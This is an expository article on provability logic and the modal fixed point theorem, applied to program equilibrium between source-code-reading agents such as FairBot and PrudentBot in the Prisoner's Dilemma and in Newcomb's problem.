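# Using provability logic and modal fixed points to formalise how one agent's behaviour depends on another's

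## The problem of dependence without causation, and the logic it needs

Provability logic is a branch of modal logic that studies what a mathematical theory can prove about its own proofs. Logicians developed it in the 1970s from Gödel's incompleteness theorems. In the 2010s several researchers, many of them connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied it to a problem in game theory and decision theory. Two computer programs that can read each other's source code may depend on each other even though neither causes the other to act. Provability logic can make that dependence precise by expressing each program as a formula about what is provable of the other and solving the resulting equations.

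The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once. Each player either cooperates (C) or defects (D). Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses the following payoffs, with the row player's payoff first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Switching from C to D raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. Each player therefore does better by defecting, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player gains by deviating alone), although it gives each player 1 and mutual cooperation would give each 2.

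There is an old argument for cooperating anyway. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s and quotes the version in Howard's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988). The argument is that if the other player is as rational as I am and in the same position, we will reach the same decision, just as two good students doing the same sum reach the same answer. The only possible outcomes are then 2 each if we cooperate or 1 each if we defect, so I should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning "superrationality". Neither player influences the other; their decisions match because they are solving the same problem in the same way. Whether similarity of mind is enough to justify cooperating is controversial, and the researchers who turned to programs replaced it with something a player can check.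 Ken Binmore had already suggested in the 1980s that a game between machines could begin with an exchange of their codes, though he considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.

### Programs that read each other

*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines the game between programs using a fixed set of programs, each of which halts and returns C or D when given any program in the set as input. Each player submits a program from this set instead of an action. Each program is run on the other's code, and the table above gives the payoffs for the resulting pair of actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player could get a higher payoff by switching programs while the other does not. The definition also works for any number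 of players, and *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies it in that form to programs written by language models.

The set includes the constant programs CooperateBot, which always returns C, and DefectBot, which always returns D. Access to source code allows other equilibria, but two DefectBots are still in equilibrium, so mutual defection remains a possible outcome.

Critch points out that a program in this game outputs its decision to cooperate only after the causal process that rewards it for cooperating. The reward comes from the opponent's prediction, which the opponent makes from the source code, so the output comes too late to influence that prediction. Yet a player choosing a program still has good reason to care how the opponent's action varies with the program's output.

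The most natural program for the job, X, takes the code of an opponent Y, computes what Y returns on the code of X, and returns the same. This works immediately against CooperateBot or DefectBot, but against itself X never stops, because each copy must wait for the result of another simulation. A time limit does not help much. If each copy simulates its opponent for k steps, the simulated copy spends those steps on its own simulation, so every outer copy runs out of time and returns its default move. Two copies of X then defect against each other if the default is D, while a default of C lets any opponent get 3 points by wasting k steps and then defecting.

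The alternative with the longest history is to compare source code. CliqueBot, as Barasz and colleagues name it, is this program:

```
CliqueBot(X):
    if X = CliqueBot then return C
    else return D
```

R. Preston McAfee presented such a program in 1984, and Howard independently did so in 1988. According to LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, Howard's version was written in BASIC, and McAfee's was a formula of recursion theory, the mathematical theory of computable functions. Moshe Tennenholtz arrived at the same rule in 2004 and showed that two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. They do so because each gets 2, while any other program that faces CliqueBot meets defection and gets at most 1. CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, meaning that no opponent can defect against it while it cooperates, because it cooperates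 only with itself.

Small changes can destroy this cooperation. In Critch's example, the program defects against a copy of itself with one irrelevant change, such as an added comment. A version in Python and a version in C++ also defect against each other. Each player must therefore submit the same version of the same program, which is how Oesterheld (2018) describes Tennenholtz's proposal in *Robust program equilibrium*, and this requires some agreement before the game begins. A programmer can add a list of acceptable opponents, but then the programmer, rather than the program, does all the reasoning about whom to trust. In *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, Nakayama generalised Howard's program to one that also recognises similar programs as kin, but this kinship still depends on the programs' form.

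A cooperative program should respond to its opponent's behaviour, regardless of the program text that produces it. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, tried conditioning on behaviour directly by looking for "fixed points", assignments of actions that satisfy every player's rule at once. Barasz and colleagues object that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none. For example, if two programs each copy the other, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both fixed points, and nothing selects between them. If one program copies the other while the other does the opposite, there is no fixed point. An account of dependence has to yield exactly one answer, and the modal fixed point theorem supplies one when each rule refers to what is *provable* about the other program instead of what that program does.

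### Why ordinary implication is not enough

Once both programs are fixed, so are their outputs. Whether program X returns C on input Y is a mathematical question, like whether 2 + 2 = 4. In *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2017), remarks that among the natural numbers it makes no sense to call 1 + 1 = 2 the cause of 2 + 2 = 4. Neither fact comes about at a particular time, and we can't change the first to see what happens to the second.

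When X defects, the truth value of an ordinary "if" statement cannot show whether the program Y would have rewarded or punished cooperation. Let A be the statement that X cooperates with Y, and B the statement that Y cooperates with X. The implication A → B is false only when A is true and B is false. Since A is false here, A → B is true, but so are A → ¬B and the implication from A to any claim about prime numbers. In a textbook decision problem, the outcome is a function of the action, a variable which can take different values. Here, as cousin_it notes, the action and the outcome are both sentences without free variables, and they are connected because one contains the code number of the other.

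The proposal is to ask whether A → B is *provable* from a fixed system of axioms. This is a stricter condition than truth, and a false A does not automatically satisfy it, because the axioms may be unable to refute A. Provable implication can measure dependence only because some false sentences cannot be refuted. The problem remains when the axioms do refute A, since they then prove A → B for every B. These "spurious" proofs cause difficulties for agents that choose actions by proof.

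Using proofs may also avoid the endless simulation. Duclaux and colleagues observe that a completed simulation of a program is a proof of what the program does. A proof need not be a simulation, since one can often prove what a program returns without running it, just as one can prove a statement about all even numbers without checking each one. We need some logic to determine whether two programs that each look for proofs about the other can ever finish, because the question involves self-reference.

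### How arithmetic refers to itself

The usual proof system is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. I.e. its formulas are about 0, 1, 2 and so on, and any statement about programs or proofs has to become a statement about numbers first. Gödel numbering does this. It assigns to each formula φ a numerical code ⌜φ⌝, and since a proof is a finite sequence of formulas, proofs receive codes too. A mechanical check settles whether the number m codes a correct PA proof of the formula with code n, and PA can express every mechanical check of this kind. Write Proof(m, n) for the formula that does so. The *box* is then an abbreviation:

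□φ means: there is a number m such that Proof(m, ⌜φ⌝).

□φ is an arithmetical sentence, in PA's own language, which means that φ is provable in PA. PA may or may not prove □φ. "PA ⊢ φ" is our statement, made from outside PA, that PA proves φ.

Barasz and colleagues likewise represent a program, the agent X, as a formula with one free variable. Replacing the variable with the Gödel number of Y gives the sentence X(Y), which stands for "X cooperates with Y". Its negation stands for "X defects against Y".

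A program such as CliqueBot mentions itself in its own definition, which looks like a vicious circle. The diagonal lemma shows that it is not: for every formula F(x) with one free variable there is a sentence ψ such that

PA ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝).

In words, ψ holds exactly when its own code has the property F. Critch gives the proof in a more general form with extra parameters. Let e be the function that takes the code of a formula θ(x) and returns the code of θ(⌜θ⌝), the sentence obtained by substituting θ's own code for x. This function is computable, so PA can represent it. Let β(x) be the formula F(e(x)), and let ψ be β(⌜β⌝). By the definition of β, ψ is equivalent to F(e(⌜β⌝)). Since e(⌜β⌝) is the code of β(⌜β⌝), which is ψ, it follows that ψ is equivalent to F(⌜ψ⌝).

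The counterpart for programs is Kleene's recursion theorem, which lets a programmer write code that can use its own full text without reading it from anywhere. Programmers call this quining, and Barasz and colleagues use the word for both techniques.

### Löb's theorem

Three facts about the box carry nearly all of the reasoning. Martin Löb isolated them in the 1950s. For all sentences A and B:

- **Generalisation.** If PA ⊢ A, then PA ⊢ □A. A proof of A is a finite object, and PA can verify that it is a correct proof.
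- **Distribution.** PA ⊢ □(A → B) → (□A → □B). Given a proof of an implication and a proof of its antecedent, one more step proves the consequent.
- **Iteration.** PA ⊢ □A → □□A. PA can carry out the verification behind Generalisation in general terms, for any proof of A there might be.

The list does not include □A → A, "if A is provable, then A is true". One would expect PA to prove this of every sentence, since everything PA proves about the numbers is true. Löb's theorem states that PA proves it only where it is idle:

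If PA ⊢ □A → A, then PA ⊢ A.

Löb's theorem grew out of a question that Leon Henkin posed in 1952. Gödel had studied a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence H equivalent to its own *provability* is provable. H is true if it is provable and false if it is not, which does not obviously settle the question. Löb's theorem shows that PA proves H, because PA ⊢ □H → H follows from the way H is built.

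The proof below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*. Assume PA ⊢ □A → A. By the diagonal lemma there is a sentence B with PA ⊢ B ↔ (□B → A). Then PA proves each of these lines:

1. □B → □(□B → A), from the equivalence for B, by Generalisation and Distribution.
2. □B → (□□B → □A), from line 1 by Distribution.
3. □B → □□B, by Iteration.
4. □B → □A, from lines 2 and 3.
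5. □B → A, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. B, because line 5 is the right-hand side of the equivalence for B.
7. □B, from line 6 by Generalisation.
8. A, from lines 5 and 7.

Critch illustrates how strange the result is with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If PA could prove the seemingly harmless statement that *if* the hypothesis is provable, *then* it is true, then by Löb's theorem PA would prove the hypothesis itself, even if it were false. A sound system therefore cannot prove that it is reliable about a particular sentence unless it already proves that sentence.

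Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is ⊥, the symbol for a contradiction. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. If PA proved this sentence, Löb's theorem would give PA ⊢ ⊥, so PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. □⊥ is then the simplest example of a sentence that is false but that PA cannot refute. Because PA cannot refute it, there are sentences B for which PA does not prove □⊥ → B.

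Löb's theorem matters for the study of agents because of its form. Patrick LaVictoire, in a report whose opening appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), explains that the theorem illustrates the basic self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. If an agent cooperates whenever it finds a proof of cooperation, a sentence of the form □A → A is true by construction. This leads two copies of FairBot, an agent that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent does, to cooperate with each other.

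### The logic GL

Reasoning about boxes seldom depends on which formulas stand inside them. Gödel–Löb provability logic (GL) keeps the boxes and drops the arithmetic. Its formulas consist of variables p, q and so on, the contradiction ⊥ and the truth ⊤, the usual connectives, and □. Its axioms are

- all propositional tautologies,
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B),
- □(□A → A) → □A.

There are two rules: from A and A → B infer B, and from a theorem A infer □A. The last axiom is Löb's theorem written as a formula that PA itself proves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it first appeared in modal notation in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not deal with arithmetic. Iteration is not on the list because it follows from the rest. Substituting A ∧ □A for A in Löb's axiom gives a formula whose antecedent follows from □A and whose consequent, □(A ∧ □A), yields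 □□A.

The standard texts are George Boolos's book *The Logic of Provability* and Per Lindström's *Provability Logic: A Short Introduction* (1996). Barasz and colleagues take from Lindström the theorems that connect GL to agents. The first is *arithmetical soundness*, which says that if we replace the variables of a GL theorem with any sentences of arithmetic and read □ as provability in PA, the result is a theorem of PA. This holds because each axiom translates into something PA proves, and each rule leads from theorems of PA to theorems of PA. So we can replace p with "X cooperates with Y" and q with "Y cooperates with X", calculate in GL, and trust the result as a fact about the two agents.

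Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL is also complete, meaning that if every translation of a modal formula is provable in PA, then GL proves the formula. So if GL does not prove a formula, at least one of its translations is not provable in PA. For example, GL does not prove □p ∨ □¬p, so there is an arithmetical sentence that PA can neither prove nor refute.

The Alignment Forum page *provability logic* points out that if GL fails to prove a formula, some translation of it is unprovable in PA, but a particular translation may still be a theorem. This is a limitation when reasoning about agents, because one nearly always has a particular translation in mind. Formulas without variables, such as ¬□⊥ or □□⊥ → □⊥, avoid the problem because they have only one translation, and GL proves exactly those that PA proves. This matters for agents that defect when no proof exists, since to know what they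 do one must know that PA *fails* to prove something.

GL also has a practical advantage over PA, because an algorithm can decide whether GL proves any given formula, while no algorithm can do this for PA and every sentence of arithmetic. The memory the GL algorithm needs grows only polynomially with the length of the formula. The choice of PA matters little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result of de Jongh and others (1991) that GL's soundness and completeness hold for a wide range of theories, some much weaker than PA, provided that they prove no false existence claims of a simple kind.

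### Stronger systems, and what an agent really does

Agents sometimes need to know that a proof does *not* exist, and PA alone is too weak for this. For example, PA proves that DefectBot defects against every X, but it cannot prove that there is no proof of DefectBot cooperating. A proof that DefectBot cooperates, together with the proof that it defects, would make PA inconsistent. Proving that no such proof exists therefore amounts to proving PA consistent, which PA cannot do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

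The remedy is to add consistency as an axiom, and to repeat this as needed. LaVictoire and colleagues define PA+0 as PA, and PA+(n+1) as PA+n together with the axiom that PA+n is consistent. In modal notation, that axiom is ¬□…□⊥ with n+1 boxes, so PA+1 adds ¬□⊥ to PA, and PA+2 adds ¬□□⊥ to PA+1. PA+1 does prove that PA has no proof of DefectBot cooperating. PA+1 cannot prove its own consistency, which takes PA+2, and so on up the sequence. GL can express provability in all these systems with its single box, because a proof from an extra axiom is a proof of a conditional: PA+1 proves φ exactly if PA proves ¬□⊥ → φ, written □(¬□⊥ → φ).

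Because several proof systems are involved, provability in one of them cannot define an agent's action. Barasz and colleagues define it by truth instead. X cooperates with Y if the sentence X(Y) is true in the *standard model* of arithmetic, which contains only the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and defects if it is false. The model must be specified because the axioms of PA also hold in certain structures that contain additional, infinitely large "numbers". In some of these structures □⊥ is true, because one of the extra elements satisfies the formula for coding a proof of a contradiction. No ordinary number satisfies it, so □⊥ is false in the standard model.

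Since PA and every PA+n prove only truths, a proof in any of them settles what an agent does. But for some agents, none of these systems has such a proof. For example, one can write an agent X that cooperates if and only if all the systems PA+n taken together are consistent. They are consistent, so X cooperates, but no PA+n proves that it does. By contrast, for any two of the agents that LaVictoire and colleagues define, some PA+n decides how they act against each other.

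However, truth in the standard model is defined for sentences, whereas a program has to halt. A program that defects when PA has no proof of some statement cannot confirm by search that no proof exists, because it would have to check infinitely many proofs. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore give their agents an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether a statement is provable. They regard it as a conceptual simplification because versions of Löb's theorem exist for proofs of limited length.

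## Writing the agents and their situation as modal equations

A program that can query an oracle about provability is easy to translate into modal logic, because each query becomes a box. For example, in a very small world, an agent can press a switch or wait, and a light turns on if the agent presses the switch. The agent's goal is to have the light on.

```
World():
    if Agent() = press then return on
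    else return off

Agent():
    if PA proves "Agent() = press → World() = on" then return press
    else return wait
```

The quoted statement refers to the source code of both programs, which the agent obtains by quining.

To turn the programs into equations, we first name a proposition for each action and each outcome. Let a stand for "Agent() = press" and o for "World() = on". Both are sentences of arithmetic, because the language of PA can express "this program, with this oracle, halts and returns n". We then read off from the code when each sentence is true:

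o ↔ a

a ↔ □(a → o)

World runs Agent and uses the result, so a stands outside any box in the first line. Agent only reasons about what World returns, without running it, so everything in its condition stands inside a box. We can prove both equivalences in PA by going through the code line by line, and after that we need only the equations to work out what the agent does. Replacing o with a in the second line leaves one equation with one unknown, a ↔ □(a → a).

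### Slepnev's equation and "logical causality"

The agent's line is the equation from which Slepnev's post starts. cousin_it defines F(a, o) = □(a → o) and looks for sentences A such that

A ↔ □(A → o).

The variable a is true if the agent acts and false otherwise, and o is the outcome the agent wants. The agent acts if and only if it is provable that acting implies the outcome. The outcome may be a fixed sentence or, as with the light, a formula that contains a.

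cousin_it's post had appeared by early November 2014, since a comment of 5 November 2014 links to it, as do three posts from later that month. The date displayed on the Alignment Forum, 24 August 2017, is therefore not the original publication date.

Slepnev claims that the equation captures a kind of "logical causality", which is available even where nothing causes anything in the ordinary sense. An action leads to an outcome in this sense if PA proves that the action implies the outcome, and an agent can pursue its goals by acting on such implications. In the small examples he solves, A makes the outcome true unless the outcome is false by definition. In a reply, Abram Demski objected to the term "logical causality". Slepnev's original motivation was the practical case of programs that try to influence a larger program that contains them. He suggests that this may be a good description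 of our own world, at least from a program's point of view.

Under this equation, the agent checks only whether acting is *sufficient* for the outcome. If the light provably comes on whatever the agent does, then "acting implies light" is also provable, and the agent presses a switch that makes no difference. The agent also treats its two options differently, since it needs a proof to press but waits by default. An agent that compares its options needs a longer formula, with a box for each implication it considers. Modal UDT, which searches for the action that provably leads to the best outcome, has such a formula.

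Demski also counts it as an advantage of the approach that nobody has to mark where the agent is in the world. Suppose the light comes on only if both the agent and a second program, written differently, press. If PA proves that the two programs return the same action, then it proves that a → o, even though the second program's name appears nowhere in the agent's code. The agent therefore treats any program provably equivalent to itself as a copy of itself.

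### Why the agent must reason and the world need not

If Agent ran World to see whether the light comes on, neither program would finish, because World runs Agent. Arbital's *Modal combat* gives this regress as the reason modal agents may not run each other's code. They instead consult a halting oracle, which determines whether a program, such as a search for a proof, ever stops.

In the equations, the same mistake appears as a missing box. An agent that presses exactly when the light comes on has the equation a ↔ o. Together with o ↔ a, this gives a ↔ a, which every sentence satisfies, so it does not determine what the agent does. If pressing instead turns the light off, we have o ↔ ¬a and therefore a ↔ ¬a, which no sentence satisfies. Boxes prevent both problems: if every occurrence of the unknown is inside a box, the modal fixed point theorem guarantees exactly one solution, up to provable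 equivalence.

This is why an agent's formula must be *fully modalised*, with every variable inside a box. The formulas □(a → o) and ¬□o ∧ □(a → □o) are fully modalised, but a ∨ □o is not, because a is outside the box. Outcome variables must be inside boxes as well as action variables, because if o were outside a box, substituting the world's formula for o could put a outside a box too.

The world's formula needs no such restriction. Every o in the agent's formula is already inside a box, so whatever we substitute for o, whether a, ¬a or a more complicated formula, ends up inside that box too, and the resulting equation for a is still fully modalised. It is enough that one side reasons about the other instead of running it.

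The translation also works for longer programs. Suppose an agent has three actions and one outcome o that it wants. It takes action 1 if PA proves a₁ → o. If there is no such proof, it takes action 2 if PA proves a₂ → o, and otherwise it takes action 3. This gives one equation for each action:

a₁ ↔ □(a₁ → o)

a₂ ↔ ¬□(a₁ → o) ∧ □(a₂ → o)

a₃ ↔ ¬□(a₁ → o) ∧ ¬□(a₂ → o)

A program that asks the oracle a fixed, finite list of questions can receive only finitely many patterns of yes and no. We write each pattern as a conjunction of boxes and negated boxes. The formula for an action is the disjunction of the patterns that lead the program to take that action. Every such formula is fully modalised, as long as the program uses nothing about the world except the oracle's answers.

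### Decision theories and decision problems

Benja Fallenstein, who worked on modal agents with Barasz and LaVictoire, put this into a general format in a reply to cousin_it's post. It separates the agent's method of choosing from the situation in which it has to choose, so that we can combine any method with any situation. For m actions and n outcomes:

- A *decision theory* is a set of fully modalised formulas F₁, …, Fₘ, where Fᵢ states when the agent takes action i. The variables are a₁, …, aₘ for the actions and o₁, …, oₙ for the outcomes.
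- A *decision problem* is a set of formulas G₁, …, Gₙ, where Gⱼ states when outcome j occurs. The variables are a₁, …, aₘ, and they may stand inside or outside boxes.

To find what a decision theory does in a decision problem, we replace each oⱼ in the F formulas with Gⱼ. This leaves m equations in the m unknowns a₁, …, aₘ, and the solution gives the agent's action. Putting that solution into the G formulas gives the outcome. In the light example, the decision theory is the formula □(a → o) and the decision problem is the formula a.

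An agent takes exactly one action, and exactly one outcome follows. The formulas must therefore be provably *mutually exclusive and exhaustive*, meaning that GL proves that exactly one of F₁, …, Fₘ is true, and likewise for G₁, …, Gₙ. The three-action agent above meets this condition because its three right-hand sides cover all possible answers from the oracle without overlapping. Slepnev's general version has no such condition. It treats each assignment of true or false to a₁, …, aₘ as a separate choice, so m sentences encode 2ᵐ options. Using one sentence per action is easier to read, and for two actions we can write a₂ as an abbreviation for ¬a₁.

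Fallenstein's first version allows an agent's formulas to mention its own actions, as □(a → o) does. These mentions can always be removed, because the fixed point theorem lets us solve for the actions in terms of the outcomes. Slepnev's equation, a ↔ □(a → o), is an example. In GL, □(□o → o) is equivalent to □o, by Löb's axiom in one direction and Distribution in the other. So □o satisfies the equation, and by the uniqueness of fixed points the equation reduces to a ↔ □o. The shorter formula determines the same action in every decision problem, but it no longer mentions what acting implies.

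### When the situation is another agent

In the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs, the outcome depends on an opponent that has a formula of its own. Barasz and colleagues therefore describe an agent by how it responds to an arbitrary opponent. Write [X(Z)] for the sentence "X cooperates with Z". Informally, a *modal agent* is one whose action depends only on what is provable about the opponent's actions against it and against certain simpler agents. Precisely, X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank lower than k, and a fully modalised formula φ, such that for every agent Z

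PA ⊢ [X(Z)] ↔ φ([Z(X)], [Z(Y₁)], …, [Z(Yₙ)]).

An agent of rank 0 has no simpler agents to refer to, so its formula has only the variable p, for [Z(X)]. CooperateBot has the formula ⊤ and DefectBot has ⊥. FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it, has □p. All three have rank 0. PrudentBot, another agent from the same paper, has rank 1:

[PrudentBot(Z)] ↔ □[Z(PrudentBot)] ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬[Z(DefectBot)])

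PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The second condition tests how the opponent acts towards a third party, and DefectBot is simple enough to fill that role.

The ranks prevent a new kind of regress. Barasz and colleagues compare them to Russell's theory of types, which sorts sets into levels so that no set can contain itself. To work out how X and Y act against each other, we must first know how X acts against the simpler agents in Y's formula, and how Y acts against those in X's. Each of these preliminary games replaces one of the two players with an agent of lower rank, so the sum of the two ranks falls at every step and the process ends with games between agents of rank 0. If two agents could each use the other as a test case, the process might never end.

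The definition does not mention X's own action, and Barasz and colleagues prove that including it would not enlarge the class of modal agents. If φ includes boxed statements about what X itself or the simpler agents do against Z, the resulting agent is still a modal agent of the same rank, because the fixed point theorem again removes the extra variables.

The definition also prevents an agent from responding to the text of its opponent's program. Two agents Y and Z are *behaviourally equivalent* if PA proves, for every agent, that Y and Z act alike against it. A modal agent X must treat such a Y and Z alike, because the sentences that go into its formula when it faces Y are provably equivalent to those for Z, and replacing sentences in a modal formula with provably equivalent ones gives a provably equivalent result. CliqueBot cooperates with an exact copy of itself but not with a rewritten,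 logically equivalent one, so it is not a modal agent.

The equivalence must be provable, not just true. For example, ⊤ and ¬□⊥ are both true, but PA proves only the first, so □⊤ is true while □¬□⊥ is false. A modal agent can therefore treat two opponents differently even if they always act alike, when PA cannot prove that they do.

### Newcomb's problem in two forms

Barasz and colleagues call the Prisoner's Dilemma with exchange of source code analogous to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case for theories of rational choice. In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces two boxes, the first containing $1,000 and the second containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the second box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the million in the second box if it predicts one-boxing and leaves the box empty otherwise. Taking both boxes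 yields $1,000 more whatever the second box contains, but only agents predicted to one-box find the million.

Let A1 stand for one-boxing, A2 for two-boxing (¬A1), and B for "the second box is full". The payoffs in terms of A1, A2 and B are always the same, but to complete the decision problem we must say how B depends on the agent. The predictor may run the agent's program and fill the box if the agent one-boxes, so that B is A1. Or it may search for a PA proof that the agent one-boxes and fill the box if there is one, so that B is □A1.

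| Payoff | In general | Predictor runs the agent | Predictor searches for a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | A2 ∧ B | impossible | A2 ∧ □A1 |
| $1,000,000 | A1 ∧ B | A1 | A1 ∧ □A1 |
| $1,000 | A2 ∧ ¬B | A2 | A2 ∧ ¬□A1 |
| $0 | A1 ∧ ¬B | impossible | A1 ∧ ¬□A1 |

When the predictor runs the agent, the payoff depends only on what the agent does. Two of the four outcomes drop out by propositional logic, and "A1 implies $1,000,000" is provable from the decision problem alone, whatever the agent's formula may be. (The agent uses an oracle, so a predictor that runs it needs one too.)

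When the predictor searches for a proof that the agent one-boxes, two agents can take the same action and get different payoffs. An agent that one-boxes unconditionally has the formula ⊤, and an agent that one-boxes if and only if PA is consistent has the formula ¬□⊥. Both one-box, since PA is consistent. PA proves that the first agent one-boxes, so the predictor fills its box and the agent receives $1,000,000. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so the predictor finds no proof that the second agent one-boxes and leaves its box empty, and the agent receives nothing. A commenter in the discussion *If proofs of one-boxing and two-boxing are both valid* makes the general point that a predictor won't necessarily figure out every true statement about the agent.

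The two forms also differ in what the agent can prove about its own choice. To show that one-boxing leads to the million, it now needs A1 → □A1, "if I one-box, then it is provable that I do". The decision problem does not supply this, so whether PA proves it depends on the agent's own formula. PA proves it by Iteration if A1 is equivalent to a formula of the form □φ, but does not prove it if A1 is equivalent to ¬□⊥. The $1,001,000 outcome never occurs, because PA proves only truths, but to rule it out PA would have to prove □A1 → A1. By Löb's theorem, PA proves this only if it proves A1 itself.

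A sentence such as "the predictor predicts one-boxing" can therefore stand for several formulas, and □A1 is not the only one that uses a proof search. A predictor might look for a proof of *two*-boxing and fill the box unless it finds one, which makes B the formula ¬□A2. The □A1 predictor can err only by leaving the box empty for an agent that one-boxes, while the ¬□A2 predictor can err only by filling it for an agent that two-boxes. For example, suppose an agent two-boxes unless PA is inconsistent, so that A1 is □⊥. PA cannot prove that this agent two-boxes, so the ¬□A2 predictor fills the box and the agent leaves with $1,001,000.

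The outcome also depends on the strength of the predictor's proof system. A predictor that uses PA+1 fills the box if □(¬□⊥ → A1), and it does reward the agent that one-boxes only if PA is consistent. The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* discusses a version, due to Gary Drescher, in which the agent has enough computing power to simulate its predictor and appears to do worse as a result.

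## Solving the equations to find what each agent does

Substituting the world's formula into the agent's formula gives an equation a ↔ φ(a), in which every a on the right is inside a box. The equation determines the agent's action only if it has a solution and all its solutions are equivalent. Two theorems about GL guarantee both conditions.

Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved the first, the *modal fixed point theorem*, independently of each other in 1975. Let φ(p, q₁, …, qₙ) be a modal formula in which every p stands inside a box. Then there is a formula ψ(q₁, …, qₙ), which does not contain p, such that

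GL ⊢ ψ(q₁, …, qₙ) ↔ φ(ψ(q₁, …, qₙ), q₁, …, qₙ).

We call ψ a fixed point of φ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up the theorem as saying that self-reference is not really necessary. The diagonal lemma lets us build a sentence that refers to its own provability, and the theorem supplies an equivalent sentence that does not refer to itself. Barasz and colleagues add that any qᵢ that appears only inside boxes in φ also appears only inside boxes in ψ. A fully modalised formula therefore stays fully modalised when we solve for one variable.

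The second theorem is that the solution is unique up to provable equivalence. For agents we need this for all sentences of arithmetic, since "Agent() = press" is a sentence about a program and we do not know in advance that any modal formula is equivalent to it. So let A and A′ be any two sentences for which PA proves A ↔ φ(A) and A′ ↔ φ(A′), and write E for the sentence A ↔ A′. Then PA proves each of these lines:

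1. □E → (φ(A) ↔ φ(A′)), because A and A′ occur here only inside boxes, where we may exchange sentences that are provably equivalent.
2. □E → E, from line 1 and the two equations.
3. E, from line 2 by Löb's theorem.

The boxes matter in line 1. If φ(p) is just p, line 1 becomes □E → E, which is what we were trying to prove and which PA does not prove in general. Both ⊤ and ⊥ solve p ↔ p, and nothing solves p ↔ ¬p. Once the p on the right is boxed, each equation has exactly one solution. Henkin's equation p ↔ □p is solved by ⊤, and Gödel's equation p ↔ ¬□p by ¬□⊥.

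Having every occurrence of p inside a box is sufficient for a unique solution but not necessary. The equation p ↔ (p ∨ ¬p) has p outside any box, yet its only solution is ⊤. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* lists finding a condition that is both necessary and sufficient as an open problem.

### Solving by substitution

Suppose first that φ has a single box with p inside it. We can then write the equation as

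p ↔ B(□D(p)),

where D(p) is whatever stands inside the box and B is the rest of the formula. The solution is

H = B(□D(B(⊤))).

To find it, replace the whole box with ⊤, which leaves B(⊤), and then put B(⊤) in the place of p in the original formula. In Gödel's equation, p ↔ ¬□p, B is negation and D(p) is p. Replacing the box with ⊤ gives ¬⊤, which is ⊥, and putting ⊥ in the place of p gives ¬□⊥. So a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability is equivalent to the consistency of PA. We can check the answer by putting it back into the equation, which gives

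¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥.

The left-to-right direction is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem stated in GL, which says that if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove its own consistency. The other direction is easier, because an inconsistent PA proves everything.

Löb's axiom lets the recipe begin by treating the box as true, even though this looks like assuming the conclusion. If S stands for D(B(⊤)), then H is B(□S). We have to show that H is equivalent to B(□D(H)), and it is enough to show that □S and □D(H) are equivalent.

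- Assume □S. Then □S is equivalent to ⊤, and by Iteration it is provably so. Replacing □S with ⊤ turns H into B(⊤), and therefore D(H) into S. This shows that GL proves □S → (D(H) ↔ S). Since □S gives □□S, the same replacement works inside a box, so □S implies □D(H).
- Assume □D(H). From the implication just proved, GL proves D(H) → (□S → S). Putting boxes around both sides gives □D(H) → □(□S → S), and Löb's axiom leads from □(□S → S) to □S.

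The method also works if the formula contains other variables. For example, Arbital uses it to solve p ↔ ¬□(q → p). Replacing the box with ⊤ gives ⊥ again, and substituting ⊥ for p gives ¬□(q → ⊥). This simplifies to ¬□¬q, which contains q but not p.

An equation with k boxes has the form p ↔ B(□D₁(p), …, □Dₖ(p)). The method replaces the boxes with ⊤ one at a time, which gives k smaller equations with k − 1 boxes each, and solves these first. If Hᵢ is the solution when the i-th box is replaced, the solution of the full equation is B(□D₁(H₁), …, □Dₖ(Hₖ)). This soon becomes laborious by hand, because each of the k smaller equations leads to k − 1 more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1990 paper by Reidhaar-Olson for a short proof of the theorem and a very efficient algorithm.

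### Solving world by world

If the equation contains no variables except its unknowns, a quicker method uses only truth values. It evaluates each formula as true or false at each of a sequence of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The connectives work as usual within a world, and □φ is true at a world if φ is true at all lower worlds. World 0 has no lower worlds, so every formula of the form □φ is true there.

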